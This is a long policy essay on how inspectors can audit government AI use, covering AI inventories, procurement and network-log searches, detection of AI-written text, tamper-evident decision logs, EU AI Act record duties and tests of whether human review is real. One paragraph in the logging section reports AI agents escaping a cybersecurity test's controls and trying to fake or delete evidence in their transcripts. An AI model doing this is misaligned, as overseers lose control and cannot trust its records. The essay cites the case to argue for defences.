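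The growth of the federal inventory is hard to interpret because better reporting and greater use of AI both raise the count. FedScoop reports that NASA listed 425 uses in 2025, an increase of about 2,260%, which implies about 18 the year before. NASA accounts for roughly a quarter of the government-wide increase. When FedScoop asked whether the growth came from better reporting or new uses, Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings replied, "It's probably both and also NASA." Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) puts the number of participating agencies at 56, while Brookings puts it at 41.

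Many entries also contain too little information to be much use to an inspector. Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses in operation lacked some of the required information about how the agency manages their risks. GAO found at least one flaw in 62 of the 126 entries in the IRS's internal inventory. One entry covered three uses of the same model. The IRS had built the model to help select tax returns for research audits, and two other units had since begun using it to choose whom to audit for suspected noncompliance. The inventory team had lost more than three-quarters of its staff and had suspended its quality reviews.

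The Small Business Administration published no AI inventory until March 2026, although a 2022 law required one every year, according to GAO's second *Artificial Intelligence* report of 2026. Officials could not determine why, citing poor documentation and staff turnover. But FedScoop reported that the agency had an internal list of 21 uses from 2024, so at least some of its staff knew what AI it was using.

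New York State's first inventory, published in December 2025, is much less complete. Zou found that the 13 agencies that reported any AI listed only 19 programs in total. The Department of Motor Vehicles listed tools for translating forms and verifying documents but left out the facial recognition it has used against fraud since 2010. The state's technology office had not independently validated any entry. Clara Langevin of the Federation of American Scientists told Zou that agencies could disagree about whether they have to report, for example, software that flags cases for investigation.

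In December 2025 New York State enacted a second inventory, which would have covered automated decision-making tools more generally, but repealed it two months later, according to the Manhattan Institute. A simple formula that stops people's benefits can therefore stay off the state's list. According to City & State (2026), the state comptroller found in August 2026 that New York City still had no complete inventory, three years after an audit criticised the city's "ad hoc" approach.

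Britain requires central government to publish a separate public record for each algorithmic tool that interacts directly with citizens or significantly influences decisions about people, with narrow exemptions, according to the UK government. There were 59 records in May 2025, according to the UK government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), and 125 by April 2026. OECD's *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* reports that by the end of 2025 departments had published records for every tool within the rules that they had identified by March of that year. This is progress, but it leaves out tools the departments had not found and tools used by the public bodies attached to them.

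A public register can omit most of a government's AI systems. The Netherlands opened a public algorithm register in December 2022. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 central government organisations what AI they had, and they reported 433 systems. Only 5% of these were in the register, though registration was not yet a legal duty.

Agencies have little reason to keep complete inventories of their AI systems, because listing a system creates paperwork and invites questions, while omitting it usually has no consequence. An inspector should therefore treat an inventory as the agency's own account and compare it with evidence the agency compiled for another purpose.

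### Purchasing records, network logs and staff

Purchasing records are useful because agencies keep them to pay their suppliers. Zou used state contracts to establish that the New York State Police use Dataminr, an AI threat monitor, although the force does not appear in the inventory. The union in Nassau County also found its "bot" in the county's contracts. According to Brookings, contractors were involved in 72% of the fully deployed federal uses for which agencies reported who developed them, so a thorough search of contracts ought to find most of the systems that matter.

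IRS procurement officials told GAO that contracts tend to describe the result the agency wants and may never mention AI. A contract for "identity verification services" is one example. An inspector would do better to search for words that describe what the software does, such as "score", "predict", "classify" and "transcribe", and then ask the supplier how it works. The IRS had not yet examined thousands of contract documents, even though it owned contract-management software whose AI function could search their full text.

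Reviewing contracts will not uncover the use of free chatbots, and it may miss AI features added to existing software. An office that bought a case-management system in 2021, for example, may have received an AI assistant in a routine update, with no new purchase to review.

Network logs can fill part of this gap. If an office has approved no chatbot and its computers connect to one 300 times a day, somebody is probably using it without permission. The logs show much less about why, because web traffic is normally encrypted. An ordinary log records the site's address and the amount of data sent, but not the medical file that an officer pasted in. The agency could install software that decrypts and stores all traffic, but it would then hold a second copy of claimants' medical details, along with its employees' private messages.

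An agency can check the accounts it provides more easily than staff's personal ones, because it can usually keep a record of each user's prompts and answers. This is a good reason to give staff an approved chatbot, even in an office that strictly limits AI. Without one, staff may use their own phones, where the office network cannot record their activity.

Good figures on unapproved AI use by public employees are scarce. *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 59% of American state and local government employees said their agency had made an AI application available, but this figure does not show how many of the other employees used AI anyway. In a 2025 survey of workers in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, nearly half admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's rules,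 and more than half said they had hidden their use of it. That survey covered all kinds of employers, and AI use changes so quickly that both surveys are already old. Still, the amount of hidden use suggests that a manager who asks staff directly will get an undercount.

An old survey technique makes it safer for employees to admit that they have used an unapproved chatbot on a case. Each employee privately tosses a coin. Those who get heads answer "yes" whatever the truth is, and those who get tails answer truthfully, so nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" is an admission. If 60% of a large office answers "yes", about 50 points come from the coin. The other 10 come from the half who answered truthfully, so about 20% of staff have used an unapproved chatbot. Some people will still answer "no" out of caution, but inspectors can use the results to decide which offices to visit.

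### Estimating how many systems are missing

Comparing two incomplete lists of systems can give an estimate of how many are on neither. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. They catch some, mark them, put them back and later catch some more. If 40% of the second catch have marks, the first catch probably took about 40% of the fish.

Suppose a city's AI register has 60 systems and a search of its purchasing records finds 50, of which 20 are also in the register. The register therefore includes 20 of the 50 purchased systems, or 40%. If it also includes 40% of all the city's systems, then its 60 entries are 40% of the total, and the total is 150. In general, with n₁ systems on one list, n₂ on the other and m on both:

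N ≈ n₁n₂/m = (60 × 50)/20 = 150

The two lists together contain 60 + 50 − 20 = 90 different systems, so about 60 of the estimated 150 are on neither. This estimate is rough because, with an overlap of only 20 systems, chance alone could put the true total between about 110 and 190.

The formula assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that a system's presence on one doesn't change its chance of being on the other. Government software probably breaks this assumption, because the register's staff and the purchasing office are both more likely to notice a large, expensive system than a small one. Suppose a city has 100 large systems and 100 small ones, and each list has a 60% chance of including any given large system and a 10% chance of including any given small one. Each list will contain about 70 systems. About 37 will be on both, of which 36 are large. The formula then gives (70 ×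 70)/37, or about 132, when the true number is 200.

The estimate entirely leaves out systems that cannot appear on either list. If staff also use 100 free chatbots and home-made scripts that nobody bought or registered, n₁, n₂ and m stay the same, and so does the estimate. The result is therefore usually best read as a minimum.

The estimate can also be too high. Some IRS officials did not realise that contractors' AI belonged in the inventory. If a city makes the same mistake, its register will leave out the systems that appear in purchasing records, and the overlap between the two lists will be too small. Poor matching also reduces the overlap. For example, the register may call a system "Claims Integrity Tool" while the contract uses the supplier's brand name. If the inspector misses five of the 20 matches, her estimate rises from 150 to 200. Brookings notes that some federal entries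 have no lasting identification number, which makes such mistakes likely. Putting the same number on the contract and the inventory entry would be a cheap remedy.

A third source can be used to test the estimate. If there are 150 systems and 90 are on at least one list, about 60% of the systems in the third source should also be on a list. If the inspector finds 30 systems in network logs and only ten are listed, instead of the expected 18, the true total is probably well above 150. She could also pick ten offices at random and search them thoroughly. This takes more work, but it does not depend on the two lists being independent.

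### Detecting text written by AI

An office's letters and decisions may show signs of AI use even when its contracts and logs do not. It is easier to measure how much of a large collection of documents AI helped write than to prove whether a person or AI wrote a single letter.

*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much of the text in a whole collection of documents AI helped write. The method relies on language models using some words more often than people do. Suppose a certain word appears in 1% of letters that people wrote and 5% of letters that AI wrote. If it appears in 2% of an office's letters this year, AI wrote about a quarter of them, because 2% is a quarter of the way from 1% to 5%. The researchers combined many words to get a steadier estimate. They estimated that by late 2024, AI had helped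 write about 18% of the text in consumer complaints to a US financial regulator and nearly 14% of the text in United Nations press releases.

The same example shows why this cannot prove whether AI wrote a particular letter. Out of 1,000 letters, AI wrote 250 and people wrote 750. The word appears in about 12 of the AI letters and about eight of the others. An inspector who treated every letter containing the word as AI-written would be wrong about 40% of the time and would miss nearly all the AI letters.

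Detectors for individual documents use far more evidence than one word, but the reliability of their flags depends heavily on how common AI writing is. If AI wrote 100 of 1,000 documents, a detector that catches 90% of AI text and wrongly flags 5% of human text will flag 90 AI documents and 45 human ones, so a third of its flags are false. If AI wrote only ten of the 1,000, the same detector will catch nine and wrongly flag about 50, so more than four in five flags are false. A flag is therefore weaker evidence of a breach when most officials obey the ban.

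The best detectors are now much better than this. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested several. The best commercial one, Pangram, had error rates close to zero on medium and long passages, and held up well against tools that disguise AI text. If a detector wrongly flags only 0.5% of human text and catches 90% of AI text, about one accusation in 20 would be false in the first example. That is accurate enough to justify questioning an official, but not dismissing him.

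These tests used the language models of 2025, and text from newer models may be harder to detect. The detector could also mistake official letters for AI writing, because people write them from templates in stiff, repetitive prose. An agency can check for this cheaply by running the detector on a few thousand of its letters from before November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. People wrote practically all of those letters, so almost any that the detector flags are false positives.

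Even a perfect detector would show only whether AI wrote a text, while most bans concern whether AI made the decision. The detector would flag an officer who studies a claim, decides it herself and lets a chatbot write the letter. It would miss a colleague who accepts the chatbot's decision without opening the file and then types the refusal in his own words, although only he has broken a decision rule. The proposed California amendment to void AI-made laws would have the same problem. Detection is better suited to a duties rule that reserves drafting itself for people.

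For decision rules, detection is most useful for choosing where to inspect. If the share of AI-written refusal letters in one office jumps from 5% to 60% in a month, an inspector has good reason to go there and read the decision logs.

### Secrecy for police, defence and security

The federal inventory leaves out AI used by the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, and any AI elsewhere that forms part of a national security system. New York State's *N.Y. State Technology Law Section 103-E* lets the technology office withhold information that would endanger the security of the state's computer systems or that the state's freedom of information law protects. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* recognises that publication could harm law enforcement or commercial interests, or help people "game" a process.

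These concerns are legitimate, but the details of a system usually need much more protection than the fact that it exists. A fraudster who knew that a benefits office's model flags claims above €900 would claim €890, though he would gain very little from learning that the office uses a fraud model, which he probably assumed already.

What American police agencies disclose supports this distinction. Brookings counted 170 law enforcement uses in the Justice Department's published inventory and 86 in the Department of Homeland Security's, so agencies can evidently disclose many uses of AI and still do police work. The New York State Police listed none, although state records already showed its contract for Dataminr. Leaving Dataminr out therefore kept almost nothing secret, but it misled anyone who relied on the inventory.

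Criminal investigators at the IRS had left several AI tools off even the agency's internal list. They told the Government Accountability Office (GAO) that they did this partly because federal guidance was unclear, and that listing the tools might have revealed too much to people outside law enforcement. GAO suggested a brief general entry in the main inventory and a separate, detailed list for sensitive tools. This seems right, because overseers would know from the general entry that there are sensitive tools to ask about.

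OMB also sensibly requires agencies to publish everything in the federal list except the details they cannot release, and forbids them to withhold a use to hide a violation of the law or avoid embarrassment. An agency that waives any of the required safeguards for a secret use must still count that use in a public total. New York has published no such total for its withheld systems, so nobody outside the government can tell whether its list is short because agencies use little AI or because they withheld much of it. A legislature could require every public body, including the armed forces, to publish at least the number of systems it has withheld. A foreign government might learn something from a sudden rise in that number, but the body could report a range instead, such as 50 to 100.

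A number alone is not enough to enforce a ban, and the exempt bodies are those where breaking it could do the most damage. Someone outside their chain of command, such as an auditor with a security clearance who answers to the legislature, therefore needs to see the full list. The security services can fairly object that a complete list of a country's military AI would be valuable to foreign spies. The auditor could reduce that risk by reading each service's list on that service's premises instead of collecting the lists in one place.

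## Records that show who made a decision

An inspector who has found the model that flags disability claims still has to work out whether a person or the model decided each claim. The signed decision letter is little help, because a clerk who approves a flag after ten seconds sends the same letter as an officer who has read the whole file. The inspector needs a record that the office's systems made at the time of each decision.

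She also needs a precise claim to check. Zhao (2026) argues in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that nobody can check a statement such as "a person approves every external email" until it specifies the policy, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes those records. A benefits office could make a claim that evidence could disprove, for example that in March an authorised officer opened the file and gave reasons before each disability allowance stopped.

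### The record of one decision

Suppose the model flags the warehouse worker with the bad back, and this time an officer considers the case properly. The record might look like this:

| Time | What happened | Which system recorded it |
|---|---|---|
| 09:02 | Officer 208 signed in with her staff card and PIN | Login server |
| 09:14 | Version 3.2 of the model gave the claim a score of 0.87 and recommended stopping the allowance | Case system |
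| 09:15–09:24 | She opened the March medical report and a letter from the employer | Document store |
| 09:26 | She continued the allowance because "the employer's letter is older than the March scan, which shows the injury is worse" | Case system |
| 09:27 | She signed the record | Signature service |

The card and PIN identify the officer, but the record also has to show that she had the authority to decide. Otherwise, a trainee could make a decision that the law reserves for senior staff, and the record would look complete. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for running AI agents, lists authority among the things to record about a human decision, along with the information presented and any changes the person made. If an AI agent carries out the decision, the record should connect the agent to a responsible person. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law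 at the Speed of AI*, point out that current technical protocols can show that an agent had permission to act but not who is legally responsible for it.

The office has to save the model's exact output, because running the model again later may give a different one. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, had a language model sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers by topic, five times in one day with the same settings. The answer changed at least once for 5.42% of the questions. Yorke had also lost the raw outputs from an earlier experiment when the cloud environment that stored them disappeared, and a benefits office could as easily lose its records this way.

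Timestamps show the order of events. In the Colombian ChatGPT case, a record of when the judge wrote his reasons and when the chatbot answered would have been much better evidence than his own account, provided he had used a system that the court could log.

The officer should then sign the whole record electronically, including the model's output and the list of documents she opened, because a signature on the letter alone proves only that she approved the letter. Her card contains a secret number, which it combines with the text of the record to produce a code. Anyone with the matching public number can use this code to check that her card signed the record and that the text has not changed since.

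The approval must also be specific. In a worked example by Zhao, a user clicks to confirm an email in an AI agent's chat window, and the agent sends a document to a press address. A separate server issues permissions for such emails, but it has none for that recipient and document. The click proves only that the chat window registered a confirmation under the user's account. Similarly, a click on "process today's stops" does not show that anyone decided the worker's case. Zhao would allow a person to approve a limited batch of emails at once, partly because confirming each one may encourage automation bias. That is reasonable for emails, but if the law requires a person to decide each claim, one signature on 200 refusals is strong evidence that nobody decided them individually.

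### A log that exposes later changes

An office that has broken the rule has a reason to edit its records. A tamper-evident log uses hashes to make such edits detectable. A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a text, and changing one character of the text produces a completely different fingerprint. Each entry in the log includes the fingerprint of the entry before it. In this example, the clerk approves the flag without reviewing it. The fingerprints are invented and much shorter than real ones.

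| Entry | Content | Fingerprint of previous entry | Fingerprint of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:14:05 Model recommends stopping the allowance | none | 7c1e |
| 2 | 09:14:15 Clerk approves | 7c1e | b93a |
| 3 | 17:00:00 Office sends the letter | b93a | 4f08 |

The worker appeals, and a manager changes the time in entry 2 to 09:26:15, so that the clerk seems to have spent 12 minutes on the case. The fingerprint of entry 2 is now 21d5, but entry 3 still contains b93a. Anyone who recalculates the fingerprints will find this mismatch.

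A manager who controls the whole log can get around this by recalculating every later fingerprint, which takes a computer seconds. The new chain is consistent, but it no longer ends in 4f08. To detect the change, someone outside the office must have received 4f08 before the manager made it. An outside copy also helps if someone deletes the newest entries, since the shortened chain still passes the check. *PerceptFence* (2026) acknowledges this limitation in the log of its own screen-sharing software. If the office sends out its latest fingerprint every night, a manager has until that night to falsify the day's entries. Sending it every few minutes would shorten that window at almost no extra cost.

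The national audit office would be well placed to hold the fingerprints, because it answers to the legislature and a fingerprint reveals none of the worker's medical details. The software's supplier may also want to hide mistakes, so it would be a poor choice. Brömme (2026), in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, proposes a blockchain, a shared public ledger that no single organisation controls, but accepts that other outside record-keepers could do the job. A government whose citizens trust its auditors probably doesn't need a blockchain. The office that made the decision could also print the fingerprint of the worker's record on his letter, so that his lawyer could prove it if the office produced a different record at his appeal.

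Fingerprints can't restore a lost log, so the office also needs an encrypted backup that its own managers cannot delete, perhaps at the state archive. A certified electronic seal on the latest fingerprint would help in EU courts. As *Mandato* (2026) notes, the EU's rules on electronic signatures require courts to presume that sealed data is intact, so a party who alleges tampering has to prove it.

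The AI may also interfere with records. In 2026, OpenAI's models escaped the controls on an internal cybersecurity test and reached outside systems. Brömme reports that independent investigators found that the agents had tried to fake, edit or delete evidence in their transcripts. An agent that processes claims should therefore not be able to write to the log of human approvals.

#### Decisions missing from the log

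A chain of fingerprints, or hash chain, protects only what someone put in the log. Zhao cites an experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and false entries in logs kept by an AI agent's own software. A hash chain over those logs detected none of them, while a separate log outside the software revealed all 28.

An auditor can check a benefits office's decision log against treasury payments, because stopping an allowance changes what the treasury pays. If the treasury stopped 1,012 allowances in March and the log contains 1,000 decisions to stop one, she has 12 cases to investigate. She should also look for logged decisions with no matching payment change, which may be errors or inventions. This comparison will miss applications that software rejected without logging them, since no payments had begun. To find those, she could compare the log with the incoming post and online forms.

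Disproving the office's claim is much easier than proving it. The auditor can disprove it by finding one stopped allowance with no approval in a log she knows to be complete. To support the claim, she has to account for every allowance that stopped in March. If the office has lost part of the log, Zhao would have her report that the claim is undecidable and name the missing record. This is fair to an honest office whose server failed, but it also rewards a dishonest one for losing a record that would disprove its claim. A legislature could presume that software made any decision that lacks a complete record, and let the office rebut this with other evidence.

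### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act requires some of these records, but much less than a decision rule needs. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, where those events help to identify risks and monitor how the system works. AI that evaluates eligibility for essential public benefits is high-risk, according to the European Commission's *Essential Services*, so the duty covers the model that flagged the worker. But Article 12 does not require the log to include the officer's name, the documents she opened or her reasons.

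A separate article covers human oversight. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system. An officer could have all these abilities without using them. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026), which describes software for keeping such logs, says that logging can support oversight but does not by itself satisfy the Act's oversight duties.

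The European Commission's *Article 26* requires offices that use high-risk systems to assign competent people to oversee them, and to inform affected staff and their representatives. Offices must also keep the logs for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control" (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 26*). If the logs are on a contractor's servers, the office may be able to say that they are outside its control. Six months is also short for a benefits dispute. A better rule would require the contractor to hand over the logs and the office to keep them until the last possible appeal has ended.

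The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. The log must identify them and record the time of use, the database searched and the input that produced the match. If each person would accept one false match in five, and they judge independently, both will accept only one in 25. The benefit is much smaller if the second person can see that the first has already approved. A recital that Mishcon de Reya reproduces allows both people to work for the same body, and one of them to be the system's operator.

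EU or national law can waive the two-person check as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum. This exception is large, since those are probably the fields where public bodies most want to use remote identification, and where a false match can lead to an arrest.

These are among the duties that the EU has postponed. The dates in the amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, are:

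| High-risk systems | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Those the Act lists by use, including benefits and biometric identification | December 2, 2027 |
| Those in products that EU safety law already regulates | August 2, 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities, if their design has not significantly changed | August 2, 2030 at the latest |

A benefits office that starts using a model in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design could therefore wait until August 2030 to comply. For that reason, some offices may hurry to install systems before the deadline.

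### Sealed records of attacks

The AI Act does not apply to purely military systems, whose records have to satisfy foreign inspectors as well as domestic ones. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) accept that checking software for a hidden autonomous mode is "virtually impossible", because an update can make a drone autonomous. They propose that governments instead keep evidence of human control over each attack, which inspectors could examine afterwards. Both belonged to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which campaigns for limits on military robots.

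Their scheme would work as follows:

1. The operator's console records what she saw, the commands she gave and video of her hands on the controls. It also records codes identifying her and her commander, which could come from physical keys that each must guard.
2. The state keeps the part of this record that covers the moments up to and including the order to attack.
3. A "glass box" in the console, so called because its hardware and software are open to inspection, calculates the record's fingerprint and stores it with the time of the order.
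4. The console sends the fingerprint and time to a second glass box on the weapon, which also records when the weapon fired. The order must come before the shot.
5. Inspectors from a treaty organisation visit periodically, check the boxes and collect the fingerprints.
6. If another government questions an attack, the state opens the record to an inquiry, which checks that the fingerprint matches.

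The state commits itself to a record before it knows which attacks anyone will question, but reveals nothing about its tactics until someone questions one. This partly solves the problem of jamming, because a government that says an operator chose the target before the radio link failed would need a fingerprint made before the failure. The record would also preserve what the officer saw, so after an attack like the one on the school in Minab, an inquiry could check how old the images on her screen were.

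In a follow-up, *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud (2014) suggested that inspectors might also open some records at random. If 2% of a state's attacks had no human decision behind them, a random sample of 100 attacks would include at least one of these about 87% of the time.

The weak point of these records is proving that a particular person gave a command, which Gubrud and Altmann admit is difficult. A state could film an operator with her hands on the controls while software chose every target. It could also refuse to open a record, or use unregistered weapons with no glass box. Refusal would look suspicious. An attack with no fingerprint would be strong evidence of a breach, but only if investigators could show whose weapon it was.

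Gubrud wrote in 2014 that the proposal had not been widely recognized, and later researchers have mostly applied similar ideas elsewhere. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) discusses sealed declarations of warheads that states could open in stages. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a proposal for AI chips to save fingerprints of a model during training, so that inspectors could later check what a state had trained. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that tamper-resistant devices attached to AI chips might one day verify how drones make decisions, but warns that a state could stop the verification at any moment. The arrangement could still last if both sides wanted it and each could respond in kind when the other stopped. All three papers deal with proposals, so inspectors could not use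 such a system to check a drone attack today.

### Presence, thought and surveillance

Suppose the officer opens the worker's medical report, spends nine minutes making coffee, and then accepts the model's recommendation. The record would show the same times if she had spent those nine minutes reading. She could also get her reasons from a chatbot on her phone and copy them out by hand. The signature proves that someone with her card and PIN approved the text, but not that she thought about the case. Zhao notes that a log of confirmations is not evidence that the person understood the system's limits or was aware of automation bias.

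Records are much better at showing that a clerk didn't think about a case than at showing that one did. A clerk who approves a flag ten seconds after it appears, without opening the file, cannot have considered the medical evidence. An auditor can also search for 200 refusals with identical reasons. Once clerks learn what auditors look for, they may leave files open longer and vary their wording, so the records will probably become less informative.

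More detailed records would make pretence harder, but they would also put officials under close surveillance. An officer who decides 30 claims a day, with six timed entries for each, would generate nearly 40,000 entries in a working year. Her manager could use them to rank staff by speed, which would push careful officers towards rubber-stamping. The law should forbid managers from using these records to set targets or judge individual performance, and give auditors access instead. It could also limit the most detailed logging to serious decisions, much as Brömme recommends recording events according to their risk.

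Judges have a stronger objection, because a record of their searches and drafts would expose their private deliberations. Using Gubrud and Altmann's method, a judge could keep her own record of how she used AI and deposit only its fingerprint with the court registry. An appeal court or disciplinary body could order her to disclose the record if someone produced evidence that AI had decided the case.

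## Testing whether human review is real

A complete log can show that an officer opened the warehouse worker's file, but an auditor has to test her to find out whether she would have noticed a mistake in the AI's recommendation.

Most rules against AI decisions depend on whether human review is real. If officers approve the AI's output without checking it, a decision rule leaves AI deciding alone, even though a person signs every letter. A force rule can fail in the same way, and press reports list over-reliance on AI among the causes of the Minab strike.

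Lawmakers have mostly assumed that human reviewers can catch an algorithm's mistakes. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 laws, bills and other official documents. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by software, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green found that most research gave little reason to expect people to catch mistakes under any of these approaches. Nominal review can even make things worse, because it lets an agency adopt a faulty system and then blame the clerk who approved its output.

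### How well people check AI advice

Green's doubts rest partly on two earlier experiments. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) asked 554 people to estimate the risk that defendants, if released, would miss their court date or be arrested again. Each participant judged 25 real defendants whose outcomes the researchers already knew, and some also saw an algorithm's risk score. Those who saw the score predicted less accurately than the score alone, and more confident participants tended to do worse. The score also pushed estimates upward 25.9% more strongly for Black defendants than for white ones.

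In a larger experiment, Green and Chen's *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* tested whether presenting the score differently would help. The experiment had 1,156 people judge defendants and 732 judge loan applicants. Most versions made people more accurate than having no score. But people could not tell how accurate the score was in any version, even when the screen explained which facts had raised or lowered it. They did best when they had to make their own prediction before seeing the score and could then revise that prediction.

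These participants were members of the public earning a few dollars, and an official may take more care. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) gives some support for this. Nine of the studies it covers found automation bias and four found none. Those four all tested experts on tasks from their own field, and three others that tested experts on realistic tasks found only weak bias. These are few studies, though, and an expert who knows that researchers are watching may be more careful than a clerk with 120 flags to clear by the end of the day.

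Officials on the job have sometimes trusted algorithms too much and sometimes too little. Green cites research in which London police officers judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. In Kentucky, a risk tool recommended immediate release without bail money for 90% of defendants, but Green and Chen report that the share judges released this way rose only slightly, to 35%, and then fell back towards its old level. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, however, Green notes that child-welfare staff overrode many of their screening tool's errors.

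The design of the screen can make errors more likely. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took extra effort. Many offices' software creates the same problem by letting an officer approve a recommendation with one click but requiring a written explanation to reject it. Requiring a reason for either decision would remove this incentive to approve, though reviews would take somewhat longer.

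AI advice can also make caseworkers much more accurate. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that a chatbot for caseworkers in Los Angeles raised their accuracy by 40% on average, with the largest gains in the hardest cases, although they tended to use it less over a 14-week pilot. In a randomised experiment with caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in the city, those without a chatbot answered 49% of difficult benefits questions correctly. Suggestions from chatbots with at least 96% accuracy raised this share by 27 percentage points.

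Training seems to affect whether officials use such tools. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani judges to three groups. One received an AI assistant and training in how to use it, another received the assistant and only general training, and the third received only general training. Judges trained to use the assistant were more likely to adopt it. They also resolved more cases, according to The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs*. That is a benefit in a country with 2.26 million pending cases, but the increase could come from better assistance or from judges signing faster, so an auditor needs evidence about errors as well as output.

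### Michigan's fraud findings

A human check can add little when the person works from the same faulty information as the software, as happened in Michigan. From October 2013 to August 2015, the state's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to find people who had lied to get benefits. The system followed fixed if-then rules, which are described in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*. If an employer reported only a worker's total pay for a quarter, MiDAS spread it evenly over 13 weeks, much as Robodebt did with annual income. It could therefore flag people even if they had claimed benefits only for weeks when they didn't work.

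MiDAS sent such people a questionnaire. If they didn't reply within 10 or 14 days, it found that they had committed fraud. It did the same if they ticked "I needed the money", even when they had also denied giving false information on purpose. The penalty could be four times the overpayment.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed and published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

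| How the agency reached the original finding | Cases | Share reversed on review |
|---|---|---|
| Computer program alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer program, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The better-known 93% error rate, which Courthouse News reported, comes from an earlier, partial review. That review covered 22,427 automated cases, according to a Guardian article reproduced in the AI Incident Database.

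Cases that reached an investigator were wrong about half as often as those that didn't, but this doesn't prove that investigators halved the error rate, because the cases were not assigned at random. The program closed many cases because the claimant had not replied, and later reviewers overturned every finding of that kind. Investigators may have received cases with stronger evidence. In most reversed cases, the agency had overpaid someone who had not intended fraud, so a reversal did not always mean that the claimant had been entitled to the money.

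Even so, investigators' findings failed 44% of the time, and an interim review suggests why. By May 2017 the agency had reversed 6,872 of the first 14,454 cases with some staff involvement. In 72% of those reversals it had relied on averaged quarterly wages, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The court noted that staff could also apply the same if-then rules as the software. An investigator who did so without asking the employer for weekly figures would have made the same mistake as the software, even if she spent a long time on the file.

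Before MiDAS, human reluctance had given claimants some protection. One contractor recommended automation partly because "staff is reluctant to render a determination of fraud", which they considered too punitive.

Employees' accounts of their own role were also unreliable. Hyon Pak had answered three questionnaires in 2012 but not two later ones, apparently thinking they were duplicates. In December 2014 an employee typed the old answers into MiDAS and opened fraud cases. The log shows that about four hours later the cases moved from "pending adjudication" to "issue closed", labeled "batch", which marked an automatic step. Yet one employee swore that she had decided Pak's claims herself, and another testified that she saw no sign of automatic adjudication. The agency eventually reversed the findings.

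The agency's totals also conflict. In its review, the agency attributed 64% of the cases to the computer program alone, but the court cites an agency estimate that only about 14.8% of fraud findings might have been automatic. The agency presumably reached the lower figure by counting any case with staff involvement as a human decision. Michigan stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015, and the people it had wrongly accused later won a $20 million settlement, according to the University of Michigan (2024).

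### Review times and override rates

The cheapest tests use records the office already has. Caputo suggests random audits to find officials who approve recommendations faster than anyone could check them. An officer who reads 250 words a minute needs 12 minutes to read a claimant's 3,000-word file, so an approval after three minutes deserves a closer look.

An auditor can learn more from how an officer's review times vary with the length of the file. Someone who reads the files will usually take longer over 40 pages than over two. If her typical time is 50 seconds for both, she is probably reading neither. A determined officer could fake the variation by checking each file's length and waiting accordingly, but that is harder than meeting a minimum time.

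Caputo also proposes monitoring the override rate, the share of recommendations an official rejects. This rate is easy to misread. Suppose three officers each receive 1,000 recommendations from a system that is right 99% of the time, so each officer receives ten wrong ones.

| Officer | Override rate | Wrong recommendations caught |
|---|---|---|
| Reads every file and rejects nine of the ten wrong recommendations | 0.9% | 9 |
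| Approves everything | 0% | 0 |
| Rejects ten recommendations at random so as to look diligent | 1% | Probably 0 |

The officer who overrides the system most often is one of the two who do no useful work. A low override rate alone doesn't show whether an officer is really reviewing cases, because a system this accurate should rarely be overruled. Even a perfect reviewer would have a 37% chance of finding nothing to reject in 100 cases.

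The override rate becomes useful once the auditor knows how often the system is wrong. She can estimate this by asking experienced officers to decide a random sample of cases without seeing the AI's output. If their decisions show that 8% of recommendations are wrong, an officer who rejects only 0.5% must be approving at least about 94% of the errors.

### Hiding the advice until the officer has decided

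Green and Chen's most successful set-up can also serve as a test. The officer reads the file and records a decision, then the software shows its recommendation and she may change her mind. Suppose she agrees with the AI in 85% of cases before she sees its recommendation and in 99% afterwards. The recommendation has then changed her decision in at least 14% of cases, and the auditor can re-examine those to see whether she was right to change her mind.

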